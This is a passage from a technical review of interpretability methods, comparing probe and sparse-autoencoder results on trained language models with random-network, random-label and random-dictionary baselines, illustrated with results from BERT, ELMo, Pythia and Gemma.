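Real probes can miss information that a network's activations contain. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much information a multilingual BERT contains about parts of speech, and in six of eleven languages the estimate was lower than for a simple table of word vectors. In theory BERT cannot contain less, because its activations also identify the word. They attributed these results to the difficulty of training probes on limited data, and urged researchers to define *ease of extraction* properly.

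*Conditional probing* (2021) draws a different conclusion from the inequality, that estimating mutual information was never the goal of probing. It instead measures how much a layer adds to a baseline for a particular kind of probe. This measure builds on *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which counts only the information that an observer with limited computing power can use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a layer that encodes a concept in a highly nonlinear form may contain a lot of information about it but little usable information.

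Computation can create usable information. In the example with "good" and "not bad", an observer limited to weighted sums could get no information about sentiment from the two inputs, but the full bit from the two units. Those units had arbitrary weights, so a concept can become easier to read from one layer to the next even without training.

A probe that finds sentiment in layer 8 shows that the text contained information about sentiment and that the layers kept it in a form the probe could use. It doesn't show that the network learned to compute sentiment. To credit training, an investigator needs to know how much better the probe does on the trained layers than on the same layers in random copies of the model. Méloux and colleagues make the same point about parts of speech, since much of that information is already in the word embeddings.

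## Controlled experiments: probes on random networks and random labels

Researchers were comparing probes on trained and random networks by 2018, when many language networks were still LSTMs, which process a sentence word by word and update a vector after each word. A bidirectional LSTM processes the sentence in both directions and joins the two results.

### Randomising the network

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, devised ten tests of the information in a sentence's vector, each with 100,000 training sentences. They trained several networks on tasks such as translation and also tested networks with random weights. All the networks took the same trained word vectors as input, so the random ones were random only above the word vectors. These are some of the accuracies for bidirectional LSTMs, in per cent:

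| Test | Average of word vectors | Random LSTM | LSTM trained on English–French translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Whether someone has replaced a noun or verb | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Main phrases of the sentence, in order | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |

In the tense task, the main verbs in the test sentences never occurred as main verbs in the training sentences, so the probe couldn't memorise them. But in 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb has the same tense as most of the other verbs, and word vectors contain information about tense. An average of the word vectors is therefore enough to predict the tense, and neither LSTM improved on it much.

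The result for replaced words is more puzzling. An average of word vectors does little better than guessing, while the random LSTM does as well as the trained one. Without the random LSTM for comparison, a researcher might have concluded that learning to translate teaches a network to notice words that don't fit. Conneau and colleagues attributed the result to the LSTM's design but could not say which aspect of it was responsible. Of the sentences they had also shown to people, the random LSTM classed 83% as altered, and they saw no clear reason for its errors.

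Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, randomised the word vectors as well. They probed for two kinds of grammatical label: 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and adjective, and 1,327 finer "supertags" that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. Their probe had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, and they trained it on all of their labelled sentences (from a set of about 50,000), on 10% of them, or on 1%. The table gives the accuracy at the first LSTM layer of the better of two random networks and of a language model trained on 63 million sentences. For comparison, it includes the accuracy of giving each word its most frequent tag:

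| Labels | Share of labelled sentences | Most frequent tag | Random network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.7 |
| | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.0 |
| | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the labels, the random network was only 2.9 points behind on parts of speech, but with 1% of them it was 20.3 points behind and did worse than a most-frequent-tag baseline. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with many labelled sentences memorises which neighbouring words go with which tags. They tested this by training probes to identify a word's neighbours from its activation vector. The random networks beat every trained network on this task but did worse than the best trained networks on grammar. Memorised neighbours are therefore unlikely to be the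 main reason for the trained networks' grammatical accuracy.

Random networks can also reproduce findings about where a network stores information. Earlier work on translation networks found that probes tagged parts of speech more accurately from the first layer than from the second, which looks like evidence that the network handles simple grammar early. Zhang and Bowman's random networks showed the same pattern, with about 94% accuracy at the first layer and 90% at the second. When the probes were trained on all the labels, the random networks also beat every network that Zhang and Bowman had trained to copy its input, so a ranking by probe accuracy would have placed the untrained networks above those trained ones.

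Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, asked how well random networks could do if someone tried to make them good. They passed trained word vectors through three kinds of random encoder, each of which produced 4,096 numbers per sentence, and trained only a linear classifier on the result. They compared these encoders with two well-known trained ones, SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, and InferSent, which needed a large labelled data set. Over ten tasks, the best random encoder was 1.7 points behind InferSent on average and 0.4 points ahead of SkipThought. (Taking the best of three encoders for each task favours the random side slightly, and SkipThought used older word vectors.)

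One of the ten tasks was to tell positive from negative film reviews. An average of the word vectors scored 77.3% and the best random encoder 78.1%, while the trained encoders SkipThought and InferSent scored 79.4% and 79.7%. On this task, training a sentence encoder added little to the accuracy available from the word vectors alone.

Wieting and Kiela also found that the size of the vectors matters. On a question-classification task, the average of the word vectors, which had 300 dimensions, scored 81.5%, while a random projection to 4,096 dimensions scored 88.8%. A fair random control therefore needs as many dimensions as the trained network.

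### Randomising the labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and randomised the labels. They worked with ELMo, a language model with two LSTM layers on top of word vectors. They drew a random part-of-speech tag for each word in the vocabulary, with common tags more likely, and gave the word that tag wherever it occurred. "Run" might always be tagged as an adjective, and "the" as a verb. Because these tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag, and must guess for words that never occur in the training sentences.

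They called this a control task and defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

The results for ELMo's first LSTM layer were, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

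All four probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also learn an arbitrary tag for almost every word, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Much smaller hidden layers reliably restrained the probe, but dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off units during training, did not.

For a second task, the probe had to find each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. The control rule attached every occurrence of a given word the same way: to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one large hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, which is a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler probe, which multiplies pairs of activation vectors through a single matrix, scored 89.0% and 82.4%. Selectivity alone can't show whether the larger probe gained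 its extra 3.3 points on the real task by memorising or by finding real grammatical information in a form that the simpler probe couldn't read.

Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.3% on the untrained LSTM and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone gave little evidence that the second layer had learned anything about parts of speech. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained LSTM and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang inferred that on the untrained network the probe relied on recognising individual words, and that ELMo's second layer made this harder but gave the probe more general information.

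The figure of 20.6 also shows a limit of the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. By that standard, the untrained LSTM encodes parts of speech fairly well. In a sense it does, because it passes on what its word vectors contain, but its own layers have learned nothing. Random labels can reveal that a probe is memorising, but they can't distinguish structure the network has learned from structure already in the text, because redrawing the labels breaks their connection with both.

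Control tasks also rely on the assumption that the network contributes nothing to the control score. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this with a method that prompts the language model for the labels instead of training a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real tags. That gap would rank it as the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. A network that keeps word identity easy to read will help any probe with the control task, so a high control score does not measure only the probe's capacity.

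Researchers now adapt control tasks to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation vector from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when inserted into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position. Probes are scored on the probability that they rank a randomly chosen successful vector above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore can't account for the probes' success, though they might still do well on an untrained model.

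### Measuring a probe's effort

Zhang and Bowman could distinguish trained networks from random ones by training the probe on fewer labeled examples, and Hewitt and Liang could distinguish real labels from random ones by using a smaller probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, argued that both methods indirectly measure how much effort a probe needs, and proposed measuring it directly.

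Their method treats probing as sending a message. Alice has the labels and wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible, and both have the network's activations. She first sends 0.1% of the labels without compression. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on those labels, and she uses its predictions to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger and larger batches. A label to which the probe gave probability *p* costs log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.014 bits at 99%. The total is

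description length = *t*₁ log₂ *K* + the sum of log₂(1/*p*) over all later labels

where *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first batch and *K* is the number of possible labels. If the probe learns the labels from few examples, most of them are cheap to send. If it has to memorise them word by word, many are expensive. (Voita and Titov also tried a version in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, and the results were similar.)

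Description length distinguished real labels from control labels even when probes were more accurate on the control labels. On ELMo's word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on control tags, but the real tags took 173 kilobits to send and the control tags took 302. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. The real tags had the shorter description length in all ten, although accuracy was higher on the control tags in eight.

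They then replaced the weights above ELMo's word vectors with random matrices. These are the results at the first LSTM layer:

| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Kilobits, trained | Kilobits, random | Kilobits, word vectors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8% | 95.7% | 192 | 294 | 462 |
| Types of phrase | 86.4% | 77.6% | 570 | 1,081 | 1,149 |
| Grammatical relations | 94.0% | 90.3% | 74 | 106 | 175 |
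| Who did what to whom | 91.9% | 84.4% | 212 | 365 | 381 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 92.9% | 90.7% | 51 | 65 | 60 |

For parts of speech, the random layer's accuracy is 2.1 points lower and its message is 53% longer. The random layer still shortens the message by more than a third compared with the word vectors alone, because it mixes in information about neighbouring words. So a short description length isn't evidence of learning unless it is compared with the length for a random network.

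### The case for strong probes

Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers should use the best probe available, however complex, rather than favour weak ones. Every probe gives a lower bound on how much information a layer contains about a concept, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound. If the purpose of probing is to estimate that amount, a weak probe underestimates it.

That is right for the quantity they wanted to estimate, but their own argument implies that this quantity is the same for a trained network and a random one. Training can change how easily a probe extracts a concept, which researchers try to measure by limiting the probe's size, its data or its description length. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what probing is for. A researcher who wants to credit a network with having learned something needs to measure this ease of extraction in random networks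 as well as in the trained one.

Even when a probe does clearly better on a trained network than on random ones, the trained network may not use what the probe finds. Méloux and colleagues cite *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2021) as showing that probes can extract features that a network contains but doesn't use. For instance, a network trained to tell film reviews from restaurant reviews would probably keep information about sentiment because its word vectors contain it, even though sentiment doesn't help with the task.

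### A hundred random copies

The early studies used at most a few random networks, so they gave little evidence of how much random networks vary. Méloux and colleagues ran three probing experiments with 100 random copies each. Their *p*-value is roughly the share of random copies that score at least as high as the trained model.

In the sentiment experiment, none of BERT's layers did significantly better than the random copies at the customary 5% level. This means that for every layer, at least five of the 100 random copies matched or outperformed the trained model.

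The experiment's small size may have contributed to this result. With 1,000 sentences and ten-fold cross-validation, each probe trained on 900 sentences and predicted the other 100. A linear probe on BERT's vectors can fit almost any labelling of so few sentences, so it will learn some accidental patterns unless the researcher constrains it. An accuracy of 75% on 1,000 sentences also has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so noise could easily hide an advantage of a few points.

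More sentences would make the test more sensitive, but they would also help the random copies, as they did in Zhang and Bowman's experiment. When they used all their labels, the gap for parts of speech was only 2.9 points, but with about 57,000 test words, the standard error would be around 0.1 points if the words were independent. The gap between the same two networks can thus be large with few labels and small, though highly significant, with many. Testing BERT and its random copies at several sample sizes would show which of these patterns holds for sentiment.

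Pooling, the step that combines the vectors of a sentence's words into one, can also affect the comparison. Méloux and colleagues averaged the vectors. This suits a random network, since the average preserves how often each word occurs, but it may dilute information that a trained network has concentrated in a few positions. In Conneau and colleagues' experiments, changing the pooling reversed which LSTM was better at identifying which word a sentence contained. Using the last state, the translation network scored 55.6% and the random one 43.8%. Using the maximum of each activation over the sentence, the translation network scored 58.3% and the random one 88.8%. A different choice of pooling could also change the result for BERT and sentiment, in either direction.

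To probe for parts of speech, Méloux and colleagues used 500 sentences from a standard news data set and gave every word its own label and vector, without pooling. BERT's accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only those layers did significantly better than the random copies. Even those layers beat the random copies by much less than they beat always guessing the most common tag. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the word embeddings.

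This experiment also used several thousand labelled words instead of 1,000 labelled sentences, and it did no averaging. Either difference could account for the contrast, so we can't conclude from it that BERT learned more about grammar than about sentiment.

### A large Z and a small gain

The third experiment probed Pythia-160m for place coordinates, using random copies that kept the trained embeddings. In these copies, *R*², the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe accounts for, fell from about 0.45 at the embeddings to about 0.38 after the last random layer. By the final layers, the trained model was clearly better than the random copies, with a *Z* of about 25, although Méloux and colleagues describe the improvement in *R*² as slight.

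*Z* measures the improvement in units of the spread among the random copies:

*Z* = (*R*² of the trained model − mean *R*² of the random copies) / standard deviation of *R*² among the random copies

A *Z* of 25 would mean a gain of 0.05 in *R*² if the standard deviation were 0.002, but only 0.01 if it were 0.0004. The standard deviation is likely to be small in an experiment like this one, because all the copies share the same embeddings and places, and the effects of their many random weights tend to average out. So a large *Z* shows that the difference is unlikely to come from the random weights, but the difference may still be small. *Z* also doesn't show how much *R*² would change with a different set of places, because all the copies used the same set.

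With 100 copies, the *p*-value also can't fall below about 0.01, however large *Z* is. Getting a smaller value requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

If the trained layers had only passed the embeddings along intact, *R*² would have stayed near 0.45. That is 0.07 above the random copies' 0.38, which would give a *Z* of 35 with a standard deviation of 0.002. A large *Z* could therefore mean only that the layers learned to preserve the information in the embeddings. Méloux and colleagues conclude that Pythia learns to encode space beyond what its embeddings contain. To support that conclusion, the trained layers have to score above 0.45, not just above 0.38.

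### Where training makes a clear difference

Trained networks tend to beat random ones by more when a label depends on how words relate to each other. In Voita and Titov's experiment, the trained network led by 2.1 points for parts of speech but 8.8 for types of phrase. With all of Zhang and Bowman's labels, it led by 2.9 points for parts of speech and 7.6 for supertags. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, ELMo's first layer beat the untrained LSTM by only 0.9 points on parts of speech with a linear probe, but by 9.8 points at finding a word's grammatical parent with the simpler of their probes for that task. A word's identity is a good clue to its part of speech but a weak clue to which other word it depends on, so the word information preserved in a random network is less useful for finding the parent.

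Méloux and colleagues suggest going further, with a task whose answer a linear probe can't decode from the input words. Parity, which asks whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even, comes close, because no single symbol reveals the answer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports probe accuracies of at least 99.97% for parity in small trained networks, against about 50% for control probes whose labels came from other sequences. For a harder task, tracking how three objects change places, the lowest accuracy was 93.8%, against about 18% for the controls. Untrained copies of the networks would still be worth probing, because these controls change only the labels, and untrained layers can also mix earlier symbols into later positions. But information about individual symbols can't explain these results the way information about individual words can explain a sentiment probe's accuracy.

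## Controlled experiments: sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

Researchers can score a probe against correct labels, but they have no such labels for the latents of a sparse autoencoder. They instead score a verbal description of each latent by how well it predicts where the latent is active.

### How a latent gets its label and score

SAEs often have tens of thousands of latents, too many to label by hand. Heap and colleagues used a program to record how active each latent was on every token (a word or word fragment) of a large body of text. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then wrote a label for each latent from the passages that activated it most.

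The program scores the label by putting special characters around some of the tokens in a set of passages. In some passages the latent was active on the marked tokens, and in others it wasn't. The language model reads the label and tries to pick out the passages where the latent was active on the marked tokens. Paulo and colleagues proposed this test in 2024 and called it fuzzing.

Given the label "the word 'vegetables'", a language model can easily choose between a passage with marks around "vegetables" and one with marks around "insurance". If the label is "common nouns in various contexts", the model can do little better than guess, because both words are common nouns.

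The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the language model ranks a randomly chosen correct passage above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a label that always leads to the right ranking gives 1.

Detection and simulation work similarly. In detection, the language model must identify which passages contain a token that activates the latent. In simulation, it predicts how active the latent is on each token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the true values. Simulation is the original method and takes more compute. Fuzzing scores tend to agree with simulation scores, and Heap and colleagues got much the same results from detection as from fuzzing.

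All three tests measure whether a label predicts activity. None of them measures whether the transformer uses the latent, or whether training produced it.

### A one-layer transformer with shuffled weights

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer. Their main SAE broke the activations of 512 units in that layer into 4,096 latents. Because these latents might reflect patterns in the text more than anything the transformer had learned, they also trained an SAE on a randomised control. To make the control, they shuffled the entries within each of the transformer's weight matrices, which kept the same values but destroyed their arrangement.

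Many latents of the shuffled transformer were active on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable material, such as computer code, and Bricken and colleagues could not make much sense of these. The trained transformer had latents that were active on many different tokens, including latents for DNA sequences and Hebrew text. Bricken and colleagues concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone does. According to Heap and colleagues, auto-interpretability scores also distinguished the trained transformer from the random one effectively.

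Bricken and colleagues judged the shuffled transformer's other latents informally, relying on their own reading, and published the latents so that others could check. When they compared latents with single units, their annotator (a co-author) did not know which were latents and which were units.

Bricken and colleagues were more careful than many about which activations to score. A unit that responds to several unrelated things can seem to respond to only one if the investigator looks just at its strongest activations, so they took examples from the whole range of each latent's activity. They had a language model make 540 predictions for each latent.

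### Five versions of Pythia

Heap and colleagues repeated the comparison on larger models. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose original random weights are also public, in five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each:

| Version | Embeddings | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the mean and spread of the trained weights |
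| Re-randomised throughout | Random, with the mean and spread of the trained embeddings | Random, with the mean and spread of the trained weights |
| Initial weights | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Trained |

Training changes the typical size of a model's weights, which can affect how activations grow from layer to layer. Matching the mean and spread of the random weights to those of the trained weights removes that difference. This difference seems to matter, because the re-randomised versions generally resembled the trained model more closely than the versions with initial weights did, especially in the larger models.

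The noise control checks that the pipeline can return a low score. If labels for the control's latents had also scored well, high scores would be uninformative for all the versions.

Heap and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the residual stream activations at every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of the 1-billion-parameter model and every fourth layer of the largest. Each SAE trained on 100 million tokens of text and could use 32 latents at a time from a dictionary 64 times as large as the activation vector. The largest model's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so its SAEs had 262,144 latents. Heap and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE.

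The time such a control takes depends mostly on model size. Each version took about an hour on a single GPU for the 160-million-parameter model and about 70 hours for the largest.

### Scores by model size and layer

In the largest model, the average scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed close to 0.5. Heap and colleagues published individual scores for 16 latents from each version of this model, two from each layer they studied. These scores average 0.85 for the trained model, 0.87 for both re-randomised versions, 0.84 for the initial weights and 0.49 for the noise control. The trained model's scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, so a difference of 0.02 between averages of 16 scores could easily be chance.

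The gap in scores between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. Random versions of the 70-million-parameter model scored relatively low, which fits what Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer model. Scores rose with model size for every version except the noise control. They fell from early to late layers in the three smallest models, but not in the 1-billion-parameter model.

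Heap and colleagues suggest that latents become more specific, and so easier to label, as SAEs get larger. This is plausible given the size of Pythia's vocabulary, which is about 50,000 tokens. The SAEs for the smallest model had 32,768 latents, too few for each token to have its own, while those for the largest model had about five times as many latents as there are tokens in the vocabulary.

But another of their experiments suggests this isn't the full explanation. They trained SAEs on the 1-billion-parameter model with a dictionary 32 times smaller than usual and only four active latents at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly worse, yet their latents scored similarly. Where the activations come from may also matter. Bricken and colleagues used units inside the layer, whereas the residual path carries each token's embedding forward directly, which should help an SAE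 on a random transformer find single tokens.

The trained and random versions remained similar when Heap and colleagues trained some SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million, varied the dictionary size and the number of active latents, and repeated the experiment on the smallest model with five random seeds. But the scores fell sharply in later layers when an SAE was trained on only a million tokens, so the scores can be used to detect a badly under-trained SAE.

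### Why loss recovered has no random baseline

Researchers also judge SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations. On the usual measures, such as the share of variance explained, results for the random transformers were again closer to those for the trained model than to those for the noise control.

Another common measure, loss recovered, depends on the model's predictions. The investigator replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, lets the model continue from there, and sees how much worse it predicts the next token. Loss measures how bad the predictions are, and replacing the activations with zeros provides a worst case:

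loss recovered = 1 − (loss with the reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose a model's loss is 3 originally, 8 when the activations are replaced with zeros, and 4 when they are replaced with the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE then recovers 1 − (4 − 3)/(8 − 3), or 80%, of the loss. The main SAE of Bricken and colleagues recovered 79%.

A random transformer predicts no better than guessing. With 50,000 possible tokens, guessing evenly among them gives a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. A random transformer's loss is at least about that high with its own activations, and replacing them with a reconstruction or with zeros makes little meaningful difference. The formula for loss recovered then divides one accidental difference by another, so Heap and colleagues treat the metric as meaningful only for the trained model.

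A random transformer can be used to calibrate all of these measures except loss recovered, which is the only one that depends on what the model does with the activations. Loss recovered also assesses the whole dictionary at once, so a high value doesn't show that any particular label is right.

### One token or many

Heap and colleagues expected the latents of trained and random transformers to differ in kind even where their scores were alike. To measure this, they took the passages on which a latent was most active and worked out how its activity was divided among tokens. If a share *p*ᵢ of the total falls on token *i*, the token entropy is

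*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

A latent that is active only on "vegetables" has an entropy of 0. The more evenly a latent's activity is spread over different tokens, the higher its entropy.

In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones. In the random versions it tended to be lower and did not rise, so their latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens however many layers the text had passed through. The 80 published latents from the largest model show the same pattern. Each figure here is the average of eight latents:

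| Version | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised throughout | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Initial weights | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

With so few latents, score differences below about 0.1 are unreliable. The difference in entropy is much clearer. In layers 16 to 28, the lowest entropy among the eight latents from the trained model was 0.41, and the highest among the 24 from the random versions was 0.16.

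High entropy alone doesn't indicate an abstract concept. The noise control had high entropy at every layer because its latents were active on unrelated tokens. The trained model differed in that some of its latents had both high entropy and a high score. One at layer 16, for example, had an entropy of 0.41 and a score of 0.96. The passages on which it was most active were mostly European postal addresses, and its label describes numbers that serve as identifiers in formal documents. In the random versions, latents that were active on more tokens generally had worse scores.

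An average score does not show this difference. The random versions scored well because latents that respond to single tokens are easy to label. The trained model's latents in later layers were harder to label, so training may even have lowered its average.

### High scores for loose labels

The published examples also show that a label can score well even when it fits loosely. At layer 12 of the version with trained embeddings and random layers, one latent activated almost only on the token "hand". Its label, which describes references to body parts or to objects held in the hand, scored 0.92. But in three of the five passages shown, "hand" is part of the phrase "on the other hand".

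Fuzzing is unlikely to catch this mistake. A language model given a label about hands will accept marks around "hand" and reject marks around most other words. The label would fail only if the test included passages with "foot" or "elbow" marked, where the label predicts activity but the latent has none.

Some labels of random latents are just lists. One consists of the words "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog", followed by the explanation that they seem to represent central aspects, written works, food and atmospheric conditions. This label scored 0.92. A list can predict activity accurately even if its words have nothing in common, so a high score doesn't show that a latent corresponds to a single concept.

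Labels can also miss a real pattern. At layer 28 of the trained model, all five passages shown for one latent are about Procter & Gamble, but the label describes short fragments of words and scored only 0.71. This score reflects the language model's failure to identify the company as much as it reflects the latent itself. If such failures are more common for latents that depend on context, they put trained models at a disadvantage in the comparison.

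### From a claim about SAEs to a claim about metrics

Heap and colleagues first released *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* in 2025. They concluded that latents from random transformers were about as interpretable as those from trained ones, as measured by auto-interpretability. By ICLR 2026, they had changed the title to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In the new abstract, they claim similar results "in many settings" and describe the usual metrics as useful but insufficient.

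The later claim is better supported. The experiments show that a high average score can arise without training, but not that the latents are equally informative. Even the new title is broader than the results, because scores somewhat separated the versions in the smallest models, and token entropy, also an automatic measure, separated them well in the largest.

One could also argue that the SAE results on random transformers are accurate. If a random transformer gives the word "papers" a consistent direction and an SAE finds it, "active on the word 'papers'" is a correct description of that feature. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs might accurately describe the simple computation a random network performs.

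On this view, a dead-salmon artifact appears only when the explanation goes beyond the description, for example by claiming that the model has a concept of written documents. The automatic labels make this easy to do. The published label for the "papers" latent mentions academic papers and court documents, although one of the passages shown is about abrasive papers.

### Evidence about the model rather than the text

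Bricken and colleagues addressed the same difficulty by examining how a latent affects the transformer's output. An SAE is trained only on activations, without any information about how the rest of the transformer uses them. If a latent's effects on the output also fit its label, patterns in the text alone can't explain the agreement.

They gave a language model each latent's label and asked it to predict which tokens the latent makes more likely to come next. The predictions were right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for single units, compared with 50% for guessing. In a transformer with random output weights, the tokens a latent makes more likely should be arbitrary, so a label such as "the word 'papers'" would not help predict them.

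They also found that latents for DNA and for Hebrew had close counterparts in a second trained transformer, with correlations of 0.92. This is weaker evidence of learning, because agreement between models can also come from the text. Two random transformers that process the same text would presumably both have latents for "span" and "file".

All these experiments randomise the transformer and let the SAE train normally, whereas *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs themselves with random baselines.

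### Chess

SAE results have differed more clearly between trained and random transformers outside ordinary language. Heap and colleagues cite 2024 work by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess transformers than from random ones.

Heap and colleagues attribute the contrast to how concepts are distributed in the data. In language, a concept such as "serendipitous" is rare and has its own word, so a latent that activates on one rare token often seems meaningful. But a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork (a knight attacking two pieces at once), needn't be rare.

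A fork also depends on the positions of at least three pieces, and a move in a game record usually gives the new position of only one. A latent that is active on a single token therefore can't identify forks, however rare or common they are. This resembles the probing results for grammar, where trained networks had a larger advantage at finding a word's grammatical parent than at identifying its part of speech. It also suggests that random controls for language models would be more informative if latents were scored on concepts that depend on several tokens together.

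## Controlled experiments: random dictionaries and data with known features

An SAE's encoder calculates how active each latent is by taking a weighted sum of the activation vector and setting weak results to zero. Its decoder holds the dictionary of directions. Both normally start with random weights and learn from a model's activations. Heap and colleagues randomised the transformer and trained the whole SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead used trained language models and stopped part of the SAE from learning. If the usual scores measure how well an SAE has found a model's features, a restricted SAE should do much worse.

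### Three restricted SAEs

In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder's directions are random and fixed, while the encoder trains as usual. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder's weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the decoder and the activation thresholds. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, the encoder trains as usual and the decoder's directions start random but can move within a limit. If a direction's cosine similarity with its starting position falls below 0.8, the program moves it back to 0.8.

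Korznikov and colleagues ran their main experiments on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where each activation vector has 2,304 numbers, using SAEs with 73,728 latents. They repeated the experiments on layer 19 and on Llama-3-8B. They measured variance explained and label scores, and also ran two tests of how useful the latents are.

Sparse probing selects the one or five latents whose average activity differs most between examples with and without a concept, such as a profession or a programming language. It then classifies examples from those latents' activity alone, a task on which guessing scores 0.5.

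The causal editing test takes a statement such as "Paris is in France" and copies the values of selected latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit changes the model's output for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its output for the language spoken there as French. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

These are the averages of three runs on layer 12 for BatchTopK, a leading SAE design that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens, here 160 per token on average:

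| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues write that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every measure. The near-ties on reconstruction, labels and causal editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the near-tie on probing (0.69 against 0.72) comes from the frozen decoder. The two strict baselines are far behind on reconstruction. With JumpReLU, another leading SAE design, they explain 0.58 and 0.60 of the variance, against 0.85 for the fully trained SAE.

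Label scores follow the same pattern. Korznikov and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score 200 latents per SAE by detection. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, though that is still a fair number of persuasive labels for latents with random encoder weights.

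Korznikov and colleagues also compared the fully trained SAE with 30 baselines across the three layers and two designs. It was significantly better than all 30 on variance explained, 21 on one-latent probing and 20 on causal editing. One of the 30 had collapsed and explained none of the variance. With only three runs of each version, significance tests miss many real differences, so the remaining comparisons aren't evidence that the baselines performed equally well.

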